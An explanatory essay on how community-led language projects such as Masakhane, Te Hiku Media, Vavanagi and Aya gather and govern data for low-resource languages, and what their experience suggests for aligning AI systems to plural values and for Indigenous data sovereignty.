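# Lessons from community-led language technology for aligning AI to plural values

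## What are community-led language projects, and what is pluralistic alignment?

A community-led language project builds language technology, such as a translation system, a speech recogniser or the dataset behind one, with speakers of the language helping to set the goals and make the decisions as well as supplying data. Most such projects serve languages that commercial products handle badly or ignore. Two well-known examples are Masakhane, a research collective working on African languages, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech tools.

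Aligning an AI system means making it act in keeping with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the aim, within AI research, of making AI systems serve people who hold different values instead of one assumed set. The language projects are relevant to that aim because they had to decide, with real people and small budgets, whose words and judgement would go into a machine.

### How developers make a language model

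A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers build one in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in general terms. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example, documenting the developers' choices at each stage of building AMALIA, a model for European Portuguese.

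Developers start by collecting text, mostly from the web, and throwing much of it away. The AMALIA team copied 195 terabytes from Portugal's web archive, deleted everything from Brazilian (.br) addresses to reduce the amount of Brazilian Portuguese, ran language and quality filters, and kept 5.8 billion tokens. Each filter reflects somebody's idea of good text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text tend to keep writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Common filtering methods also discard text in minority dialects and small languages, partly because the software that identifies languages is unreliable on them.

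In pre-training, the model processes the collected text while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to answer a user. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so smaller teams usually adapt an existing model and inherit its developers' choices about text. AMALIA's makers started with EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, and changed only the last phase of its pre-training, adding their 5.8 billion tokens to roughly 100 billion others.

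Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically example requests paired with good answers. People write these answers or choose a model to generate them. The AMALIA team generated much of its Portuguese material with Google's Gemma 3 model. A Portuguese linguist curated 200 examples by hand, and the team added 156 entries about AMALIA itself. Together, these two hand-made sets made up about 0.002% of the fine-tuning tokens.

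Preference training comes last. Developers assemble pairs of answers, mark one in each pair as better, and train the model to produce answers more like the better ones. Values enter most directly at this stage, since "better" can mean more accurate but also more polite or more decent. A small group of people may do the judging. Peking University used 28 in-house annotators for one safety dataset, according to Ziems and colleagues. Software can also do it. In AMALIA's basic procedure, the model generated 32 answers to each prompt, and an automatic scorer picked the best and the worst. When that hurt the model's mathematics and some of its Portuguese, the team mixed in pairs built with other models, some public datasets and a safety dataset tailored to Portuguese culture. So software can make most of the judgements about which answer is better, even for a model with a Portuguese purpose and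 Portuguese owners.

### Low-resource languages

All of these stages need digital text, and most languages have little of it. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech available for training. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers and found no agreed definition of the term. A lack of data was the most common criterion, but papers also cited poverty and politics, a shortage of experts or devices, missing software, and the community's lack of say over what gets built.

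The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to its digital resources. Millions of people speak Quechua, yet researchers still class it as low-resource. Cherokee, with around 2,000 speakers, has better digital support than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, with about 50,000.

### Degrees of participation

"Community-based" can describe anything from one meeting before launch to full community control. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) warns of "participation-washing", where the language of participation hides how little participation there is. To compare projects, *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) proposes a five-level scale based on four questions: who started the project, who shapes its goals and methods, who runs the daily work, and who owns and controls the data.

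| Level | Arrangement | Languages of the projects they place there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders consult the community and run the project themselves | None listed |
| 2 | Speakers give data or feedback; outsiders plan and control | Aromanian, Khinalug |
| 3 | Speakers run the daily work on an outside design | Meher and Woirata |
| 4 | The community's priorities substantially reshape a project that did not start wholly within it | Tsuut'ina, Ladin, Nafsan |
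| 5 | The community starts, designs, runs and governs the project | Hula |

Many people who contribute to language models are not on this scale, because they wrote something on the web and a developer collected it without their knowledge.

The level 5 case is Vavanagi, a platform for Hula, a language with about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. It began in a WhatsApp group where Hula speakers were discussing Bible translation and whether AI could speed it up. A member who had a technical background but was not a web developer built the platform with AI coding tools, for under $20 in technology costs. An administrator loads English sentences, community members translate them, and reviewers check the results for clarity, cultural fit and consistency. The reviewers, who already ran the WhatsApp group, send doubtful translations back with comments instead of rejecting them.

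By the time of the paper, 77 translators and 4 reviewers had produced 12,124 sentence pairs, and 91% of the sentences had passed review on the first translation. Members in the towns, who have more spare cash and may use Hula less, pay into a prize pool, and translators, mostly in the village, earn 0.10 Papua New Guinean kina per sentence. The team added voice recording for elders who are less comfortable writing the language.

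Vavanagi's makers graded their own project. The scale also treats its four dimensions as rising together, but the Meher and Woirata project combined outside design with community-run operations and shared control of data, a mix that a single "3" does not show. A community platform can also draw on a narrow group. *Awal* (Öktem and Boudichat, 2025) describes a platform for Tamazight, a Berber language of North Africa, that collected 6,421 translation pairs and 3 hours of speech in 18 months, mainly from linguists and activists.

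### Four kinds of project

Writers often fail to distinguish community-led projects from other efforts that produce similar-looking datasets and models. Vavanagi is community-led, whereas Sarvam-1 is a regional model (one built or adapted for a country, region or language group) from the Indian company Sarvam AI. Portugal's AMALIA and Switzerland's Apertus are state-backed, or "sovereign", models. *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026) places AMALIA within a European push for AI infrastructure under European control. Aya is a multilingual dataset for which the AI company Cohere recruited volunteers to write examples in their own languages.

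Vavanagi and Aya differ in who can change or stop the project. A Hula speaker who dislikes how Vavanagi works can raise it with the people who run the group chat. An Aya volunteer can stop contributing, but the company still decides what to train.

The boundary between company and state is blurry. In November 2026 the Indian government launched Chariot-1, a family of models developed by a private firm under a government programme, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, count such partnerships as government building if the state has enough leverage to put national objectives first. A model can meet this test of state control without any community of speakers having had a say. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports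 cases where sovereign models did significantly worse than foreign ones, although many sovereign models are built on the assumption that a home-built model will capture the home culture.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Ordinary preference training has trouble with disagreement, and the standard mathematics shows why. Many preference datasets assume a Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a score $r$ and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

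$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

The formula uses one $r$ for everybody. If 70 raters out of 100 prefer A, the best fit is $r(A)-r(B)=\ln(70/30)\approx 0.85$, and training then pushes the model towards A. The 30 dissenters make the gap smaller, but the formula doesn't record whether they were careless or all came from the same region. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that fitting an "average" preference treats human variation as noise.

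They define three alternatives, which the field has largely adopted. Suppose people in some country are asked "Must adult children support their parents?" and 60% say always, 30% say only if the parents are in need, and 10% say no (the numbers are invented).

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in its reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political term for the range of opinions a public finds acceptable. Here the user would read the case for an unconditional duty, the case for a duty that depends on need, and the case against any duty. The difficulty is deciding which answers are reasonable. Requiring 15% support would exclude the third view, but including every view would create false balance.

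Steerable pluralism means that a model answers faithfully from a perspective it is given. For example, a model told to reason within Confucian ethics would defend the duty to support parents, while one told to take a libertarian view would probably treat that support as a free choice. One version is country prompting, which tells a model to answer as a person from a named country would. Steerable pluralism suits users who know which perspective they want, but it can reduce a group to a stereotype, and somebody still has to decide which perspectives to allow.

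A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. Asked a thousand times, it would say "yes, always" about 600 times. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it seems much less useful to one person deciding what to do about an ageing mother, because that person would get only one randomly drawn answer. The approach also requires specifying a population to match, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open which population that should be for a general product like ChatGPT.

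By October 2026, researchers were raising that last point about all three forms. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) classify research by what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgements define success. Those judgements can come from a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band. Of the 70 works they collected, only 29 specified both criteria clearly enough to classify. Research on steering and on matching distributions covered countries and subgroups. The four works on Overton pluralism all used a whole population, so none tested how the range of reasonable views differs between countries or subgroups.

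The choice of reference can decide whether a model passes. Suppose half of a country lives in villages, where 80% say children must support their parents, and half in cities, where 20% say so. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the national figure of 50% correctly, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. A national survey may also be the wrong reference for speakers of one language if they are a minority within a country or live on both sides of a border.

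### What language projects can show about values

The alignment literature mostly treats the question of whose judgements to use as one about survey samples. Language projects have faced it in practice, along with the questions of who does the work and who benefits. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* describes a team that recorded 24 hours of Kanien'kéha (Mohawk) speech. Community members then told the researchers that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of people who had died, and the finished dataset held about three and a half hours. The community's judgement about respect for the dead outweighed the usual wish for more data. Some communities may not want to take part in AI training at all, and a developer trying to represent everyone can easily overlook this.

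However, the evidence covers translation and speech far more than ethics or chatbots. In *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025) sorted two decades of research papers on African languages by topic. They counted 276 on machine translation and 273 on speech technology, but 36 on ethics, bias and fairness and 21 on chatbots. Their survey isn't limited to community-led research, but they credit grassroots groups with much of the growth since 2019, so community-led work probably has a similar imbalance.

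Translation raises fewer value questions than open conversation. Two Hula speakers can usually agree on whether a sentence means the same as the English, and the 91% first-pass rate suggests that they mostly did. The value choices translators do face tend to be narrow, such as whether a word borrowed from Tok Pisin, the country's lingua franca, counts as good Hula. A chatbot asked about duties to parents has to handle a real moral disagreement. Even within language technology, experience carries over only in part. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) treats Masakhane's translation work as a lesson in organisation and politics, not as direct evidence about speech recognition. Vavanagi had not trained any model when its makers described it. They planned to build a translation system first, then a speech recogniser.

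## Who supplies the language data, and whom do they represent?

A dataset in a low-resource language may come from a few dozen people, and sometimes from one. Developers who train on it treat those people's writing as representative of the whole language. So it matters how the contributors came to take part and how closely they resemble other speakers.

### Masakhane's approach: people in every role

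Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, describe how Masakhane, the African research collective, organised people to build translation systems. They divide the work among six groups:

- Content creators write or record something in the language.
- Translators put it into another language.
- Curators choose what goes into the dataset and check it.
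- Language technologists train the model.
- Evaluators judge its translations and report problems to the technologists.
- Stakeholders are the people whom the results affect, and their demand keeps the other five groups working.

For English and French, all of these people exist and help one another. Good systems lead to more translated text, which leads to better systems. For many African languages, some of these people are missing or have no contact with the rest, which makes the data worse. People write less online in a language that has no keyboard. Curators who can't read a language don't notice when software has matched a sentence with the wrong translation, or when a text mixes spelling systems. Technologists who know no speakers have to rely on automatic scores.

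Hiring workers online, as is usually done for English, was not feasible for these languages, so Masakhane's organisers recruited first at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school, and then through universities, meetups, Twitter and the press. They set no entry requirements, because relatively few people in sub-Saharan Africa get to university. They also assigned no fixed roles, so someone who joined to translate school materials could follow the tutorials, find a mentor and end up training models. Members voted on meeting agendas and shared the notes so that people could miss a week without dropping out. Foreign researchers could also join, and they taught modelling while learning from African members about the languages and the people who would use the systems.

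Within a year, Masakhane had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They published 45 benchmarks (here, trained translation models with test scores) covering more than 30 African languages, and each contributor chose the language pairs they cared about. They also found text that outsiders would probably have missed. Nigerian members translated their own religious stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo. A translator in South Africa's parliament helped a technologist obtain parliamentary translations that were officially public but hard to access because they were kept behind internal tools.

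Eleven members then volunteered to correct the models' output, often asking family or friends which wording was best. In ten days they corrected 707 translations in nine languages, just under a third of the languages covered. Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness texts, and had scored well on held-out sentences from it. The volunteers tested the models on a COVID-19 survey and on TED talks.

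The scores use BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine translation and a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The Nigerian Pidgin model fell from 23 on the religious text to 3 on the survey, even though the survey comparison favoured the model by using its own output, corrected by a human, as the reference. Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data and similar scores on the religious text, but on the survey Igbo scored 12 and Yoruba 86. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this difference to Igbo's many dialects, because the training text mixed them and the evaluator had to pick one.

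That seems plausible, but a strict Igbo evaluator and a lenient Yoruba one could produce a similar gap. Hausa is the only language for which the researchers report that two people corrected the same sentences, and the two sets of sentence-level scores correlated at just 0.56. So one person's dialect and standards can largely determine whether a model is considered good in a language, even when that person is only judging whether translations are correct.

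Dropping the entry requirements did not make the membership representative of African society either. Most of the 37 members who answered a survey in early 2020 were undergraduates. Members also met on Slack and GitHub, which a farmer without a laptop is unlikely to use.

### Masakhane since 2025

Masakhane now distributes money as well as organising volunteers. Its research foundation hosts the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which aims to give a billion Africans AI tools in their own languages by 2029. The Hub lists women, rural communities, the elderly and people with little digital experience among those it wants to benefit. Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally* announces $3 million for the Hub from Google.org, the company's charitable arm.

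The Masakhane Hub's 2025 call for proposals drew 93 applications from 22 countries, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). Four won grants, as The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* reports. The next call, which closed in January 2026, was for voice data in 18 languages and specified gender balance, according to ITWeb Africa's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa’s digital language gap*.

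The larger programme that followed, LINGUA Africa, offered grants of up to $250,000. The Hub runs it with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa. According to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, the 26 winning projects cover over 50 languages and dialects, including Tanzanian Sign Language. Twenty-one of the winners are based in Africa. The others include a university in the United Arab Emirates and the American fundraising arm of the World Food Programme.

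Under the approach described in the 2020 paper, a student interested in Fon could join Masakhane directly, whereas the January 2026 call was open only to non-profits, social enterprises and research institutions. A health institute or a farmers' organisation may well reach people who would never join a Slack channel, but it decides which of them to record and what to ask. The 2026 projects are too new to show how their contributors compare with other speakers.

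### The Aya dataset

Cohere's Aya project applied the volunteer approach worldwide. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries. They could write a prompt and an answer from scratch, edit an existing pair, or rate somebody else's. The resulting dataset has 204,114 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages, of which about 139,000 are original and the rest edited. Contributors had signed up for 134 languages, but the organisers kept only languages with at least 50 contributions.

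Contributors rated examples with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They gave Aya's original pairs a thumbs up about 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for xP3, an older dataset built by fitting existing datasets into fixed templates. This is decent evidence that fluent people write better examples than templates produce, but weaker evidence about culture, because the judges were other Aya volunteers. They also tended to approve of longer examples (the correlation was 0.27), and the project's guidelines encouraged contributors to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

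The contributors differed considerably from the world's population. About 68.1% of registered users were men and 28.5% were women, and over two-thirds were between 18 and 35. Asia supplied 58.8% of the contributions, Africa 27.4%, and the rest of the world 13.8%. The age and sex figures describe registered users rather than their contributions, so the text could be more or less skewed.

Languages often had few writers, with a median of 15. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything, including one person who wrote all the Zulu and another who wrote all the Sindhi. Aya relied on contributors to correct one another, but nobody else edited those two people's work. The amount of data also did not follow the number of speakers. Malagasy had the most, with 14,597 pairs, well ahead of English and Mandarin, while Kurdish had 79.

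A single prolific volunteer could also spread a mistake widely. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic without realising that a prompt was supposed to be a request. They used the first part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the answer.

Singh and colleagues use French to explain what this concentration can do to a culture. If most active French-language contributors come from France, the data might be full of France's history, food and songs, with little about French speakers in Québec, Togo or Senegal. Even if every sentence were true and in perfect French, fine-tuning a model on that data would train it on many questions in French with answers from France. A user in Dakar who asks in French what to serve at a wedding could then get a Parisian menu, and nothing in the data would mark this as one country's answer.

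In the French case, the paper warns about what could happen but does not measure it. One of its printed French examples is actually about an Acadian novelist from Canada. The paper does report a definite gap in Malay, where no one contributed anything in the regional dialects of several Malaysian states.

### War, power cuts and missing voices

Some people dropped out of Aya because of conflict rather than lack of interest. Burmese started strongly with 35 volunteers, but they withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar, and contributions stopped suddenly. Conflict also forced out the person coordinating Armenian. Elsewhere, power cuts and poor connections ended volunteers' video meetings early. The organisers could not send thank-you gifts to Somalia or Yemen, and posting one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated $294.

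These absences are worse than random ones because war and poverty probably affect what people think about authority, family duty or safety. A project that loses contributors to war therefore also loses views that the remaining contributors may not share. Collecting more text from those who stayed would not add the missing views, and would make their absence harder to notice.

### Volunteers, paid speakers and institutions

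A project can get language data in three main ways. It can recruit volunteers, pay speakers, or use text that institutions such as churches, parliaments and newspapers have already produced.

| Source | Motive | Coverage | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid volunteers | Attachment to the language, community, recognition | People with free time, a device and a connection | Dropout; a few enthusiasts write most of the data |
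| Paid speakers | Income, sometimes alongside attachment to the language | Whoever the project recruits, with quotas if it sets them | Fraud, low pay, screening that favours some groups |
| Institutions | Worship, government, news or business | The subjects an institution deals with, usually in formal language | One institution's outlook; little everyday speech |

Volunteers can contribute material that nobody would have thought to buy. Aya's Telugu contributors chose to add Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry that chatbots handled badly. Some contributors worked on their language with their grandparents. However, enthusiasm is hard to sustain. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes a speech-collection campaign in Peru that offered certificates and vouchers. Of the 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 finished.

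Turnout also depends on whether people hear about the project and can use the website. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that on Common Voice, Mozilla's platform for donated recordings, Pashto had 9 contributors in March 2024 and 971 in June. The organisers had translated the interface, made tutorial videos and advertised on Facebook. The new contributors were people who follow a Facebook page about Pashto, a small fraction of the language's roughly 60 million speakers.

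Paying speakers can produce a much larger and more even dataset. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes 3,000 hours of paid recordings in seven South African languages from 2,353 speakers. Common Voice had 9 hours from 28 volunteers across six South African languages. The Swivuriso team screened applicants by voice and checked identity documents and faces to keep out fraudulent applications. It paid different rates for different languages and aimed for about an hour of speech from each person, which keeps one person from supplying all the data for a language. The team seems to have accepted more from each person where speakers were harder to find. For Xitsonga, 198 people supplied 500 hours, about two and a half hours each.

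Money did not produce a balanced sample, though. Summed across all seven languages, the published counts show that women recorded about 62% of the clips, so the skew towards men in Aya is not inevitable. But 66% of the clips came from people aged 18 to 29, and fewer than 1 in 200 came from people over 60, with none in three of the languages. Swivuriso's team recruited through digital campaigns and universities as well as community outreach, which probably explains much of the skew towards young people.

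Groups paid for more skilled work are even narrower. *AfriSwitch* (2026) paid transcribers $10 to $50 an hour, above local rates, to write down African speech that switches between languages. All were college-educated and aged 18 to 35, and the paper warns that this could affect how they wrote down informal speech.

The same pattern appears in work that calls for moral judgement. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset, had three native speakers per language label text as safe or unsafe, and a coordinator checked their work. It recruited the speakers through an African AI community and preferred people with experience in linguistics, annotation or translation. They had contracts, training and pay at international standards, all of which is good practice. But that experience, while it helps people follow a labelling guide, probably makes them less typical of the people the labels are meant to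 protect.

Text from institutions is comparatively plentiful and easy to collect, but calling them "donors" is often inaccurate, since many published the text for other reasons and researchers took it later. Relying on this text limits how well models work, as the drop in Masakhane's scores outside religious text shows. It also misrepresents speakers, who will seem very devout if their language's digital record is mostly missionary writing. Singh and colleagues note a similar problem with news, which for many African languages is easier to find online than any other kind of text.

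A speech dataset can also include an institution's words read aloud by someone else. In part of Swivuriso, people read from a grain producers' magazine, a government publication, Wikipedia and manuals for goat keepers. These recordings are useful for learning how Xhosa sounds, but they contain nothing about what the readers think. For the unscripted part, teams of speakers wrote open questions in their own languages, such as one asking people to name their favourite fruit and explain why. A developer interested in values would learn more from those answers, even though the same paid speakers made both kinds of recording.

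### Why more participation is hard to get

Marivate (2026) argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that recruiting more people has limits as a response to these problems. The paradox is that developers can now add languages to a model much faster than anyone can find qualified people to check the results. Of Africa's 2,144 languages, at least 150 have some speech recognition, 64 appear in a major benchmark for language models, and 20 have a regional model that serves them.

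Participation is hard to scale. Volunteers get tired and leave, so coverage becomes uneven. Quality is harder to control when contributors have very different backgrounds. Global campaigns also tend to attract emigrants and well-connected people, who may not be those the technology affects most. Paying people doesn't remove the difficulty if the pay is poor. Marivate cites research on African workers who do safety labelling for global AI companies for little money and suffer some psychological harm.

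The shortage also gets worse the more a task depends on values. Checking a translation requires someone who reads both languages, but checking whether a chatbot's advice is tactful, safe and culturally appropriate also requires deep knowledge of a society, which fewer people have. A developer with enough Shona speakers for translation may therefore not have enough for alignment.

One partial remedy is to use the available people more carefully. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates which test questions are worth a human's time. In a common version, the chance that model $i$ gets question $j$ right is

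$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Evaluators can then concentrate on questions with a high $a_j$ and a difficulty close to the models' ability. The method needs a fair number of human judgements to begin with, which the smallest languages don't have. It also picks out questions on which models differ, and these need not be the ones on which speakers differ. So it saves labour without adding any new voices.

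Marivate's survey is a selective review, and he says its evidence is strongest for Africa. He is also a participant who worked on both the 2020 Masakhane paper and Swivuriso. But the figures from Aya and the Quechua campaign, which had different organisers, fit his account of uneven coverage and dropout.

### Speaking a language is not the same as representing its speakers

Most of these projects recruit contributors for their fluency, which is a sensible qualification for judging grammar but does not make them representative of everyone who speaks the language.

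Part of the problem is small numbers. Suppose that 60% of a language's speakers think adult children must always support their parents, and a project picks $n$ speakers at random and goes with the majority view among them. For odd $n$, the chance of getting the wrong answer is

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{\,n-k}.$$

The figure is 40% with one contributor, 32% with five, and still 21% with 15, the median in Aya. The number of examples each person writes doesn't change this, because ten thousand answers from one Sindhi speaker still reflect one person's outlook.

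The other part is selection, which a larger sample doesn't fix. In the earlier example of a country whose villages and cities disagree about supporting parents, a project that recruits only in the cities will get an answer near 20% instead of the national 50%. Recruiting another thousand city dwellers will only shrink the margin of error around the wrong number.

Some projects require more than fluency from their annotators. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, required annotators to have spent at least half their lives in the region. This helps avoid relying on emigrants whose knowledge has faded, although the paper does not claim to cover all the cultural variation within each region.

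Others don't aim for a cross-section. *ALTO* (2026), a dataset on online abuse of women, recruited women through civil society groups in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria. This was a reasonable choice, because people who know the abuse well may recognise it better than a random sample would. But that argument rests on expertise rather than representativeness, and the groups were very small. All the main annotators had degrees, the four Swahili annotators were all Kenyan, and two women, one from Benin and one from Nigeria, labelled all the "African French" data.

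For the smallest languages, a representative sample may be impossible. *Oral to Web* (2026) describes fieldwork on Bangladesh's minority languages in which researchers recorded between one and ten speakers of each language, with a median of four. A different speaker from the same community checked the recordings, and the researchers then asked community members to accept the finished data. This gives the community a chance to object, which a sample doesn't, but the result still depends on which members take part.

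Developers could at least disclose these limits. Marivate asks projects to publish the size of their teams, who the annotators were and what they earned. It would also help to publish how much each person contributed, since Aya's figures for registered users alone would not have shown that one person wrote all the Zulu. Such reporting is not yet standard practice. The released *AfriSwitch* benchmark contains no demographic information about its annotators, so developers cannot use it to compare how transcribers of different ages or regions handled the same kind of speech.

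## Who controls the data after it has been given?

Once a speaker has recorded a sentence for a dataset, someone else usually decides who may copy the recording, what they may train on it and whether they owe anything in return. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, developed its own approach to these decisions because it needed a lot of speech from people who had good reason to distrust data collectors.

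### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media belongs to five iwi (tribes) of New Zealand's far north. Its archive holds thousands of hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, including interviews with elders who were native speakers. Staff found transcribing these interviews very slow, so in 2018 they obtained a government grant to teach computers to do it (Te Hiku Media, 2022, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*).

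The station then asked the public for recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people gave 310 hours of speech with matching text, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). That is only about seven minutes each, but the total far exceeds what Common Voice's volunteers had recorded in South African languages. Te Hiku told contributors that it would act as guardian of the recordings and that they would still own their audio. A data scientist on the project thought only a Māori organisation could have collected so much. Trust probably explains only part of the response, since the station could also appeal to its listeners.

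In 2024 Scoop reported an accuracy of 92% for Te Hiku's Māori tools. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, give a more precise measure for the speech recogniser. Its word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the team changed the model's design and expanded the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. The rate is

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

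where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript.

The formula gives every mistake the same weight, but Te Hiku's staff consider some mistakes worse than others. One new version had a better error rate than its predecessor, but the language specialists noticed that it handled the local dialect worse. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakamua* (forward) sounds like *hakamua*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which is gibberish. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense. The specialists would have released it with that fault because either word gave a grammatical sentence. They held it back because of the dialect errors, since the station is accountable to the five tribes who speak that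 dialect.

The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the problem. They fixed it with about 90 hours of recordings that the public had contributed from around the country and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. A company with the same recordings could have fixed it the same way, but only if somebody there had noticed the fault and had the authority to delay a model whose score had improved.

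### Guardianship and the Kaitiakitanga licence

*Kaitiaki* means roughly "guardian", and *kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. A guardian cares for something on behalf of the people it came from, with duties to their ancestors and descendants. Te Hiku says it holds its data as a guardian and doesn't own it.

*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* gives several reasons for not releasing the data openly. Outsiders have long taken Indigenous knowledge without consent, payment or credit. Most Māori also lack the resources to build products from open data, so better-equipped companies would benefit first. Even uploading a recording to one of Google's services gives the company a right to make derivative works, which may include training models that it sells. But Te Hiku doesn't want to withhold everything, because hiding knowledge from Māori too would stop them passing it on. About 84% of the five tribes'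 members live outside the region, and an online archive lets them hear how people speak in their home region.

Te Hiku Media's stewardship licence sets terms of use that keep a community in control of its data. Users must respect the people the data came from, and any benefit goes back to them. Te Hiku has written separate versions for its tools. One covers Papa Reo, an interface that lets other people's software use Te Hiku's language tools. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists what that version forbids and explains that users must sign a binding agreement before they get access. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers a transcription website, and a third version covers Rongo, a pronunciation app.

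| Tool | Guardian of the speech that users send | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo | Whoever sent it | Uses that fit Māori customs and values | Surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech |
| Kaituhi | Whoever uploaded it | Transcribing, and sharing within the uploader's organisation | Building Māori datasets or language models |
| Rongo | Te Hiku, if the user chooses to share | Improving Te Hiku's models; Māori-led research on pronunciation | Uses by Te Hiku that conflict with Māori values or don't serve the language |

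Without the ban on building datasets, a company could run years of Māori radio through the transcriber and train a competing model on the transcripts, even if it had no access to Te Hiku's archive.

Rongo processes speech on the user's phone and sends nothing to Te Hiku unless the user decides to share it. Once the user shares a recording, Te Hiku is guardian of it and of the app's scores for it. Te Hiku can use both to improve its services and models, "including but not limited to" those for pronunciation and speech recognition. This permission is fairly broad, but it is limited to that purpose.

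The guardians therefore have much to decide. If a hospital wants to transcribe consultations in Māori, that isn't obviously surveillance, but somebody has to judge whether its plans for the transcripts fit *tikanga*, or Māori custom, and no list of banned uses can settle this in advance. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* also describes itself as a "living license" that will change as necessary. This is useful when technology moves quickly (the licence is older than ChatGPT), but it means contributors rely more on the guardians' judgement than on a fixed promise.

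Case-by-case judgement also takes time. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media says its small team can't respond to every request about the licence and gives priority to Indigenous communities. A New Zealand government lab has nevertheless made the licence its default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

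### Who should hold a synthetic voice?

The question of ownership is sharper when the data is one person's voice. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) announced the first AI voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori, which master's student Kingsley Eng built under Te Taka Keegan. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language teacher, recorded nearly eight hours of speech for it. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell her real voice from the synthetic one, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

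Keegan thinks that the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but that in Māori terms it is a treasure from her ancestors that she protects for her grandchildren. He therefore proposed that its guardians should be her three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, rather than the university. The proposal was still under discussion in May 2026.

The choice of guardian matters because a voice model can produce sentences that Katipa never said. She can't approve each one, so the value of her consent depends on the judgement of whoever runs the model. Running it also costs money, and a local technology company has donated hosting and computing power for only a year. In *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026), Keegan told Te Ao Māori News that copyright in Māori voices was incredibly important and that people had to be careful with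 their data now to avoid needing redress later.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

These projects belong to a wider movement for data sovereignty, meaning a people's authority over data about them or made by them. Privacy law mostly protects individuals, whereas Indigenous data sovereignty, as Kukutai explains, is largely about the rights of groups. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports the idea by recognising a right to control cultural heritage and the intellectual property in it. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, approved its charter in 2016.

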